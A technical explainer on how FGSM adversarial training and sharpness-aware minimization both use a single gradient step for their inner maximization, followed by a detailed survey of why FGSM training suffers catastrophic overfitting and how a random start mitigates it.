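# Single-step inner maximization in FGSM adversarial training and in sharpness-aware minimization

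## What do FGSM training and sharpness-aware minimization have in common?

FGSM adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) both train neural networks on a worst-case loss instead of the ordinary training loss. Each training step first searches for a small perturbation that raises the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the network to lower the loss at the perturbed point. Both methods carry out this search, called the inner maximization, with a single gradient step. FGSM training, named after the fast gradient sign method, perturbs the input to make an image classifier harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. SAM perturbs the network's weights to make the network more accurate on data outside its training set.

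A classifier uses its weights w, the numbers adjusted during training, to predict a label for an input x, such as the pixel values of an image. The loss L(w, x, y) measures how far the prediction is from the correct label y. The weight gradient, ∇w L, lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages this gradient over a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. The input gradient, ∇x L, lists how fast the loss changes with each input value while the weights stay fixed. Computing either gradient for a batch takes one gradient pass, which consists of a forward and a backward computation, and the number of gradient passes is a good measure of how much computation training requires.

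An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes such inputs to the nearly linear behavior of networks in high dimensions. In a linear unit with 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.02, changing every input by 0.03 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight moves the output by about 1.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move it by about 0.03. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes of 0.25 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made one of the paper's networks misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

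SAM looks for flat minima of the training loss, because flatter minima tend to go with lower test error. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low throughout a neighborhood in weight space, and sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. The choice of minimum matters because modern networks have so many weights that very different settings of them fit the training data equally well, and some of these settings do better on new data than others.

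### Two min-max problems

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that later work mostly uses:

> minimize over w: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε limits how much each pixel can change. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization.

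Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed the corresponding problem for the weights:

> minimize over w: max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + v)

In this formula, L(w) is the average loss over the training set, and ‖v‖₂ is the Euclidean length of v, the change to the weights. The full objective also includes a standard penalty on the size of the weights. The worst-case loss is the loss at w plus the sharpness at w, which is the most that a perturbation of length ρ can raise the loss.

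Foret and colleagues motivated the objective with a theorem. With high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within distance ρ of the weights w, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, doubt that this explains much. The proof concerns random perturbations of the weights, and moving from random to worst-case perturbations only loosens the bound. Yet in practice random perturbations hardly improve test error, while SAM does. They also found that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes, SAM with batches of 1,024 reached a flatter minimum than plain SGD with batches of 128 but had a higher test error (6.80% against 6.17%). So a flatter minimum does not always have lower test error, and it is not obvious that solving SAM's inner maximization more exactly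 would give a better network. The objective in adversarial training is easier to justify because it directly describes the attack.

### The single step, for any norm

Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the problem is NP-hard for adversarial inputs. Both methods therefore replace the loss with a linear approximation and solve the linear problem exactly, which takes only a few lines.

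Write z for whatever varies (the input or the weights), g for the gradient of the loss at z, d for the perturbation and r for the radius. For small d,

> L(z + d) ≈ L(z) + g·d

L(z) does not depend on d, so the task is to maximize the inner product g·d subject to ‖d‖ ≤ r. By definition, the maximum is r times the dual norm of g. The dual norm and the d that attains the maximum both depend on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

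With the infinity norm, each coordinate of d can lie anywhere between −r and r, independently of the others. The inner product is a sum of terms gᵢdᵢ, and each term is largest when dᵢ has size r and the same sign as gᵢ, so the solution is d = r sign(g). The predicted rise in the loss is r(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), or r‖g‖₁.

With the 2-norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·d ≤ ‖g‖₂‖d‖₂ ≤ r‖g‖₂. Equality holds when d points along g and has length r, so the solution is d = r g/‖g‖₂ and the predicted rise is r‖g‖₂.

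FGSM is the infinity-norm solution with the input as z and ε as the radius, so it adds ε sign(∇x L) to the input. SAM's ascent step is the 2-norm solution with the weights as z and ρ as the radius.

Let g = (2, −0.5) and r = 0.1. The sign step is (0.1, −0.1), and its predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the 2-norm, ‖g‖₂ = √4.25 ≈ 2.06, so the step is about (0.097, −0.024) and the predicted rise is about 0.206. The sign step has a larger predicted rise only because its constraint is looser, allowing a Euclidean length of 0.141 rather than 0.1. If it were shortened to 0.1, its predicted rise would be 0.177. This is less than 0.206 because the sign step moves as far along the small entry as along the large one, which is optimal when the limit applies to each coordinate separately but not when it applies to the total length.

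The choice of norm is separate from the choice of what to perturb. Foret and colleagues derived the step for every p-norm and tried the sign step on the weights of a WideResNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, but the 2-norm step gave better test accuracy. More recently, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) extended the derivation to arbitrary norms, focusing on the spectral norm, which measures how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector. For norms like this, the step that maximizes the linearized loss may not be unique.

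The linear approximation gives the exact worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. FGSM also finds the true worst perturbation for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through a fixed increasing function, because the loss depends on the input only through that score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes along the perturbation, and for a smooth loss the approximation error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) points out some tension in SAM, since flatness depends on curvature, a second-order property, but SAM chooses its direction from first-order information alone.

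### Both methods as gradient penalties

Substituting the predicted rise into each objective removes the inner maximization altogether. To first order, the two methods minimize

> FGSM training: L(w, x, y) + ε‖∇x L‖₁, averaged over examples
>
> SAM: L(w) + ρ‖∇w L‖₂

FGSM training favors networks whose loss changes little when the pixels change slightly, and SAM favors weights at which the training loss has a small gradient.

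Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved the input version for a general norm in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Their penalty has weight ε/2, not ε, because they analyze the original recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, which gave equal weight to the losses on clean and perturbed images. With the 2-norm in place of the infinity norm, the same argument yields double backpropagation, a regularizer introduced in 1991 to improve generalization. Goodfellow and colleagues also presented FGSM training partly as a regularizer, so its original purpose was closer to that of sharpness-aware minimization than the methods' present uses suggest. On MNIST, FGSM training lowered a network's error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%.

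For the weights, Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, started from the penalty and arrived at SAM. The gradient of λ‖∇w L‖₂ is λHg/‖g‖₂, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With millions of weights nobody can compute H in full, but its product with a unit vector is approximately the difference between the gradients at two nearby points, divided by the distance r between them. Let g₁ be the gradient at w, and g₂ the gradient after a step of length r along g₁. The update direction for the penalized loss then becomes

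> (1 − α) g₁ + α g₂, with α = λ/r

Setting α = 1 gives exactly SAM. This explains why SAM takes the gradient at a perturbed point but applies it at the original one: the difference between the gradients at the two points carries the curvature information needed for the penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that other values of α work somewhat better. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, test error was 18.99% with standard training, 16.53% with SAM and 16.02% with a tuned α.

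The interpretation of SAM as a gradient-norm penalty holds only for small ρ. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) shows a case where this interpretation fails. It compared networks that use ReLU, an activation function with a sharp corner at zero, with networks that use GELU, a similar but smooth function. Both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet image classification without any penalty. An explicit gradient-norm penalty improved the GELU networks up to a strength of 0.1 but harmed the ReLU networks over a similar range, while SAM worked with both. The likely reason is that ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, so the exact formula for the penalty's gradient misses the curvature that comes from crossing corners. SAM's step has finite length and does cross corners, so the resulting change in the gradient includes that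 curvature.

### The algorithms and what they cost

FGSM training does the following for each batch:

1. Run a gradient pass on the clean images to get the input gradient of each image.
2. Add to each image ε times the sign of its own input gradient, and clip the pixels to the valid range.
3. Run a gradient pass on the perturbed images to get the weight gradient, and update the weights with it.

SAM does the following:

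1. Run a gradient pass at the current weights w to get the batch's weight gradient g.
2. Move the weights to w + ρ g/‖g‖₂.
3. Run a gradient pass on the same batch at the shifted weights.
4. Go back to w and apply the gradient from the shifted weights there.

Both methods have multi-step versions that repeat the ascent. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss when used as an attack despite its name, takes several smaller sign steps, recomputing the input gradient before each one and projecting the result back into the allowed region afterwards. When the limit applies to each pixel, projection means clipping every pixel's total change to at most ε. PGD-K training uses K such steps in place of FGSM's one. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 inside a radius of 8, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The SAM equivalent, given in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware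 Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026), takes k normalized gradient steps whose lengths add up to at most ρ, then computes one more gradient at the point they reach.

| Training method | Ascent steps | Gradient passes per update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SGD | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM training | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-K training | K | K + 1 |
| SAM | 1 | 2 |
| SAM with k ascent steps | k | k + 1 |

FGSM training and SAM take about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and the seven-step PGD recipe of Mądry and colleagues takes about eight times as much. In adversarial training, a factor of two is considered low because the usual comparison is PGD training, which *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast methods, describes as the de facto standard. For SAM, the alternative is ordinary training, and *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning*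 (Lee, 2025) gives the extra computation as the reason that few real-world applications use SAM.

Both algorithms treat the perturbation as a constant in the last gradient pass. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the exact maximizer, because the gradient at the maximizer then gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition quite holds for their networks, although the adversarial loss fell steadily in their experiments. FGSM's perturbation is locally constant anyway, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. SAM's perturbation does vary smoothly with the weights, but SAM leaves this dependence out of the gradient.

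### SAM's original results

Foret and colleagues tested SAM mainly on image classification, by replacing the optimizer in existing training recipes. To make up for SAM's doubled cost, they also let the CIFAR runs without SAM train for twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) and reported whichever result was better. I

SAM lowered test error in nearly every setting. With strong data augmentation and long training, a WideResNet's error fell from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. A PyramidNet that already had heavy regularization improved less, from 10.6% to 10.3% on CIFAR-100, but 10.3% was a record at the time for training without extra data. On ImageNet, the best error of a 152-layer ResNet fell from 20.3% to 18.4%. SAM also kept that network from getting worse when training continued from 200 to 400 epochs, as it did under standard training.

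SAM had its largest effect when 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were randomized. SGD reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test data, and SAM reached 77.9%. SAM also found flatter regions, as intended. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, was about 24 at the end of a run with SGD and about 1 with SAM.

### Where the methods differ

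The most visible difference is that FGSM training perturbs the input, while SAM perturbs the weights. In a linear layer that multiplies an input x by a matrix W, an input perturbation δ adds Wδ to the output, and a weight perturbation V adds Vx. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this symmetry to argue that robustness to one kind of perturbation should bring some robustness to the other. But adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images because it fits the network to altered ones, whereas SAM always trains on the original images.

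The methods also differ in how many perturbations they compute. Changing one image affects only that image's loss, so FGSM can get a separate input gradient and perturbation for every image in the batch from a single backward pass. In SAM, all the examples share the same weights. Each example has its own worst-case weight perturbation, but *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) notes that one forward and backward pass cannot compute them all. Standard SAM uses one perturbation for the whole batch, or for each group of m examples within it, and the group size affects how well the network generalizes.

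The radii used in the two methods are not directly comparable because they measure different quantities. A common ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An image has 32 × 32 pixels in three color channels, or 3,072 numbers, so a full sign step has Euclidean length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Foret and colleagues recommend a default of ρ = 0.05, which is the length of the change to all the weights together. In a network with ten million weights, this is about 0.000016 per weight. The image perturbation is about 35 times longer, but its length is in units of brightness, while ρ is in units of weight. The scale of the weights can also change without affecting what the network computes. For example, multiplying the weights leading into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing the weights leading out of it by ten changes distances in weight space but leaves the outputs the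 same. The accuracy of a single step depends on how much the gradient changes over its length, which cannot be determined from either radius.

Probably the most important difference between the two methods is that adversarial training prepares a network for a real attacker, who acts after training and can take many steps. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 56.1% under an FGSM attack and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, so even for a network trained with PGD, a single-step test overestimates robustness. A network trained only against FGSM can abruptly lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. SAM perturbs the weights only during training, and nobody attacks them afterwards, so a poor solution of the inner maximization does harm only if it leads to weights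 that perform worse on new data.

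## Why does FGSM training suddenly lose its robustness?

For years most researchers dismissed FGSM training because the finished networks did not withstand multi-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tracked robustness during training and found that the networks became robust at first, then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs. They named this catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training ended with 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack. When they stopped training just before the collapse, the network had 38.86% accuracy under the same attack. Training with seven-step PGD reached 50.69%.

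### Measurements of the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion closely followed one such run, which trained a ResNet-18 (a fairly small convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robustness collapsed around epoch 23.

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

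Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point within ε of it. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so a single step was finding perturbations almost as harmful as those from many steps. Within one epoch, it stopped doing so.

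Robustness collapses at different times in different runs, even at the same ε. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) reports the collapse around epoch 13, while *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports it between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. Pan also saved the network every 25 batches and found that most of the fall in robustness took only 75 batches. Over the 200 to 300 batches before that, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that gradient alignment began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. This order suggests that the loss of alignment causes the loss of robustness, not the reverse.

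The name "catastrophic overfitting" is a little misleading, because PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images too, whereas an overfitted model normally does well on its training data and worse on new data. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe the failure as overfitting to the weaker attack, not to the training set.

Robust overfitting is a separate problem, closer to the usual meaning of overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines as adversarial training continues. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this gradual decline with the sudden drop in catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting also occurs in multi-step training, whereas *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) associates catastrophic overfitting with one-step attacks. Preventing one does not prevent the other. When Andriushchenko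 and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps gradient alignment high, FGSM training ran for 200 epochs without catastrophic overfitting, but training beyond 30 epochs still slightly lowered robustness on test images.

### How the step stops working

Early in training the loss is nearly linear throughout the allowed region, so the sign step comes close to the worst perturbation. Suppose that the loss on one image, along the FGSM direction, is

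> ℓ(t) = 0.5 + t

where t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is the full step of length ε. The largest loss is 1.5 at t = 1, which is where FGSM places the training example. Now suppose that the weights change until

> ℓ(t) = 0.5 + 6t(1 − t)

The gradient at the clean image still has the same sign, so FGSM takes the same full step. The loss at the end of that step is now 0.5, no higher than on the clean image, but the loss halfway along the step is 2.0. The training loss has therefore fallen from 1.5 to 0.5, while the worst-case loss has risen from 1.5 to 2.0.

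FGSM training doesn't correct this because it computes the weight gradient only at the end of the full step, so the high loss at t = 0.5 never affects an update. A multi-step attack recomputes the input gradient along the way and can find the hump, and training on the examples it finds would flatten it. FGSM's examples are about as easy as clean images, so from then on the network is effectively training on clean data, which also explains why its clean accuracy improves. In one of Pan's runs, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

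FGSM examples can even become easier to classify than the clean images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) sorted training examples by the effect of the attack, in a run that used FGSM with a random starting point and collapsed at epoch 91. After the collapse, FGSM rarely made a correct prediction wrong, and it corrected most of the network's mistakes on clean images.

The first-order view, in which FGSM training penalizes the size of the input gradient, no longer holds at this point. In the example above, the slope at the clean image grows from 1 to 6 while the FGSM loss falls. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) measured similar growth in a real network in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. After the collapse, the squared length of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value, so the length grew about sixfold.

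The explanation also accounts for why collapse happens at larger ε, since the linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training worked on CIFAR-10 up to ε = 6/255 and collapsed at larger values. On ImageNet, they saw no collapse at ε = 2/255 or 4/255.

### A network with four filters

Deep networks have so many weights that it is hard to see which ones make the loss nonlinear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters on CIFAR-10, with ε = 10/255. It collapsed in the same way as the ResNet, with PGD accuracy and gradient alignment falling together.

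One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbors. It responds to edges and outputs almost nothing on smooth areas, but it strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. From the collapse until the end of training, this filter kept its direction, while its weights and the weights leading out of it grew much larger than those of the other three filters. Setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about the value before the collapse.

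The reason lies in the ReLU units. A unit contributes to the input gradient only when it is active, which means that its input w·z + b is positive, where z is a small patch of the image, w the filter and b the bias. For a network with one filter, the gradient alignment depends only on which units are active at the clean image and which at the noisy one. If all outgoing weights are equal, it is

> (number active at both) / √(number active at the clean image × number active at the noisy image)

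On a clean image, most of the Laplace filter's units were inactive, but a little random noise activated nearly half of them. With 100 patches, if 2 units are active before adding noise and 50 are active after, the alignment is at most 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2, even though the image looks the same.

Newly initialized networks do not have this problem. Their biases are zero and their weights are random, so w·z is usually much larger than the change that noise of size ε makes to it, and few units switch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that in a randomly initialized one-layer network, as the number of filters and patches grows, the alignment is at least

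> max( 1 − √2 · E[exp(−s²/ε²)]^½ , 0.5 )

Here s is the inner product of the patch with the filter scaled to length 1, and E is the average over random filters and patches. When ε is small compared with a typical patch, the exponential is nearly zero and the bound is close to 1. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. FGSM training therefore begins with a loss surface on which it works well, and this changes only when the weights have moved far from their random starting values.

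It is unclear how far the four-filter result applies to deep networks, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find specific filters responsible for the collapse. Pan took the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most and restored their values from before the collapse. This raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. In a large network, the change seems to be spread over many layers.

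### Is the fixed step length to blame?

Wong and colleagues first suspected that the cause was a lack of variety in FGSM's perturbations. FGSM changes every pixel by −ε or ε, or in rare cases leaves it unchanged, so a network might become robust only at those values. In support of this, they found that PGD perturbations of a collapsed network tend to end inside the allowed region, whereas those of a robust network end near the region's boundary. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same shift to shorter perturbations with a different multi-step attack, even when that attack took only two steps and fooled the network on just 16% of images.

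Kim and colleagues measured this pattern. They took the images that a network classified correctly both before and after the full FGSM step, and tested 100 shorter steps in the same direction. They defined distortion as the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of the shorter steps. In a 200-epoch run with random-start FGSM, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD fell. At epoch 45 distortion went away and robustness returned, but after epoch 72 distortion returned and robustness disappeared for good. Networks trained with multi-step attacks never showed distortion. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports the same distorted region in an FGSM-trained network.

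This close match is less surprising than it looks, because PGD's smaller steps can find wrong predictions partway along the FGSM direction. Kim and colleagues went further and argued that the perturbation's fixed length, not its direction, causes the failure. Two other experiments count against this as a general explanation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran ten-step PGD training but moved each final perturbation to a corner of the allowed region, so that every pixel changed by exactly ε and the perturbations had the same fixed length as FGSM's. The network still reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD training and 0.00% with FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary and moves about that far, so its step length varies. Training still collapsed, but in a different way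 from FGSM training. The attack's steps became too short to fool the network, and no new region of wrong predictions appeared along the attack's direction.

So a fixed length is neither necessary nor sufficient for the collapse. FGSM and one-step DeepFool both rely on a single linear approximation at or near the clean image. PGD avoids the collapse even when it ends at a corner, because it uses gradients from several points to choose the corner.

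The fixed step length in FGSM training does seem to affect which step lengths the network later fails at. Teymourian and colleagues measured a collapsed network's accuracy under FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative ones, which move the image in the direction that should lower the loss. When training had used a fixed budget such as 8/255, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. In the opposite direction, it was high at −2/255 and dropped at −6/255. If the loss were linear, accuracy would only fall as the step grew in one direction and only rise in the other. They call this pattern of doing well at particular step lengths and badly at others epsilon overfitting. They propose that it arises when the perturbation is large and varies little in length or direction, and that this makes catastrophic overfitting worse. Their claim is more modest than Kim and colleagues'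 and is compatible with both experiments.

### Features that bring on the collapse

A bent loss surface explains why FGSM fails but not why the surface bends. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the data. They gave each class its own simple pattern v(y), with every pixel equal to −1 or 1, and added it to every image of that class:

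> new image = x + β v(y)

The number β sets the strength of the pattern. A network can classify the new images perfectly from the patterns alone, but an attacker who can change each pixel by ε can largely cancel the patterns when β is close to or below ε.

They then ran FGSM training at 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original CIFAR-10 images does not collapse. When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and trained as usual. When β was much larger, the network could classify robustly from the patterns alone. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy dropped to zero. The same intervention caused collapse on other datasets, in a larger network and with 2-norm perturbations.

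In the run with ε = 6/255 and β = 8/255, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the network on images without the patterns and on images that carried the pattern of another class. Until about epoch 8, the FGSM-trained network used both the patterns and the original image content, like a PGD-trained one. After the collapse it used only the patterns, like a network trained without any attack. The curvature of the loss with respect to the input rose steeply in both FGSM and PGD training before the collapse, then leveled off with PGD but kept rising with FGSM, to about 100 times the PGD value.

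They infer that a network needs a more nonlinear function to combine the simple patterns with the harder image features, and that this extra curvature makes FGSM's attack ineffective. Without an effective attack, the network can go back to using the simple patterns alone. To test this, they removed from each image any component that overlapped with the patterns, which left nothing to combine. Curvature then stayed low, and training did not collapse in any setting they tried.

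This is the strongest causal evidence so far, because changing one thing produces or prevents the collapse. It is hard to extend to natural images, where nobody knows which features correspond to the patterns. Curvature does change in the same way on unmodified CIFAR-10. Removing fine detail from the images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% from PGD training on the same filtered images. But at 16/255, FGSM training on the filtered images gave 0.0% again, so fine detail is at most part of the cause.

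*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that after catastrophic overfitting, the network had almost entirely stopped using features shared by several classes, which fits this account. The same loss occurs in robust overfitting, so it may be more a general effect of declining robustness than a specific cause of the sudden collapse.

Some images contribute more to the collapse than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) split CIFAR-10 by the size of each image's input gradient and trained on each subset separately. As the step size grew, training collapsed first on the subsets with large gradients. Pan tracked validation images through a collapse and found that those with the smallest margin between the correct class and the runner-up tended to lose their robustness first, in a similar order in two independent runs. The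 two results probably reflect the same effect, since the loss usually has a larger gradient where the network is less confident.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, also start from the gradient but look at its shape. They measure how evenly it is spread over the d pixel values with the ratio

> PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

which is 1 if a single entry holds the whole gradient and d if all entries have the same size. The cosine between the gradient and FGSM's sign step is √(PR₁/d). For the gradient (2, −0.5), PR₁ is about 1.47 and the cosine about 0.86. When a few pixels dominate the gradient, the sign step moves thousands of other pixels just as far and points mostly away from the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that catastrophic overfitting arises when such concentrated gradients meet the infinity norm's loose constraint.

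Their main evidence is that training with the infinity norm at 8/255 collapsed, while training with the 2-norm at 32/255 did not. But the 2-norm step was also about fourteen times shorter in Euclidean length (0.125 against 1.74), which would make it safer under the local-linearity explanation too. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also caused a collapse with the 2-norm, so the choice of norm probably affects how soon training fails, not whether it can.

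### Can the perturbation give away the label?

The model is sometimes more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, which would not happen if the examples had merely become harmless. The higher accuracy is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the label.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this sudden loss of robustness to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern in the training data so that the network later responds to the pattern instead of the image. They propose that a collapsed network has two pathways, one that processes the image and another that responds to class-specific patterns in the FGSM perturbation. To test this, they added a term to the training loss meant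 to keep each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. With this term, a CIFAR-10 run ended with 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 0.00% without it.

The account explains the high FGSM accuracy better than the others, and it is consistent with the finding that FGSM moves many misclassified images to the correct class. But the evidence for class-specific patterns is mixed. In the same experiments, the perturbations of different classes were clearly separate before the collapse and overlapped almost completely after it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found that perturbations became noisy after the collapse and no longer resembled the class patterns the researchers had planted. Any signal about the label would have to be weak and hidden in that noise. The added term could also have worked simply by making the perturbations more varied.

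### Does the training loss favor the collapse?

The accounts so far assume, explicitly or implicitly, that collapse lowers the training loss, but Pan's measurements cast some doubt on this. Pan kept a running average of the weights during training, which stayed robust through the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from this average to the current weights, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. Along lines that ended at collapsed weights, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value and was no lower at the collapsed end than at the robust end. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapsed region because the training loss hardly changes in that direction and so doesn't pull them back.

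This would remove the incentive from the explanation but leave the rest in place, since evaluating the loss only at the full step can easily miss a higher loss partway along it. Some incentive probably remains, though. Pan's training setup uses strong label smoothing, which replaces part of each correct label with equal weight on all classes. Even a perfect fit then has a loss of about 1.5, compared with 2.3 for random guessing. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is roughly a sixth of the range between those two values. Accuracy under FGSM also doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, which seems unlikely without a clear drop in the loss that FGSM training minimizes.

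Pan tried to restore robustness by resetting the network to an average of its weights. If the drift were only random noise, averaging would cancel most of it. The resets worked for a method with extra loss terms that tie the outputs on clean and perturbed images together. With plain FGSM training, the average drifted too, and the resets recovered only 38.34% robust accuracy. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. If collapse lowers the training loss, one would expect such a bias.

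## How can one-step adversarial training be kept from collapsing?

Resetting the weights repairs a network after the collapse has begun. Most other remedies change the attack or the training loss so that the single step keeps finding harmful perturbations. Wong and colleagues proposed the first of these, which starts the attack from a random point.

### The random start

FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) adds uniform noise η between −ε and ε to every pixel, takes a sign step of length α from the noisy image, and clips the total change to the allowed range:

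> δ = clip( η + α sign(∇x L(w, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

Wong and colleagues reported that FGSM training with a random start was as effective as PGD training and in practice took no more computation than ordinary training. They recommended a step size of α = 1.25ε and attributed the method's success to the variety of the perturbations, but the experiment with PGD perturbations moved to corners is evidence against that explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter.

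The effect on length follows from what happens to one pixel. Suppose its gradient is positive, whatever the noise. The noise moves the pixel by η, the step moves it to η + α, and clipping brings it back to ε if it has gone past. Clipping occurs with probability α/(2ε), and otherwise the pixel's change is uniform between α − ε and ε. Averaging the squared change over both cases and adding up the d pixels gives Andriushchenko and Flammarion's lemma:

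> expected length of δ ≤ √d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

The right side equals √d ε, the length of a full FGSM step, at α = 2ε, and is lower for smaller α. At the recommended α = 1.25ε, it is about 0.89 √d ε. With ε = 8/255, this is the length of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255 per pixel.

If the random start helps only because the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do equally well. In CIFAR-10 training with early stopping, it reached 45.35% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full 8/255 step. The 0.25-point gap between the first two is smaller than the variation between runs, so the shorter step explains essentially all of the gain.

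It also explains why the gain is limited. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS with α = 1.25ε worked up to ε = 9/255, compared with 6/255 for plain FGSM, but had no robustness left at 10/255. Early stopping recovers some robustness at larger radii, but robust accuracy at 16/255 was 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Shortening the step further would avoid the collapse, but the network would then train against smaller perturbations than an attacker can use.

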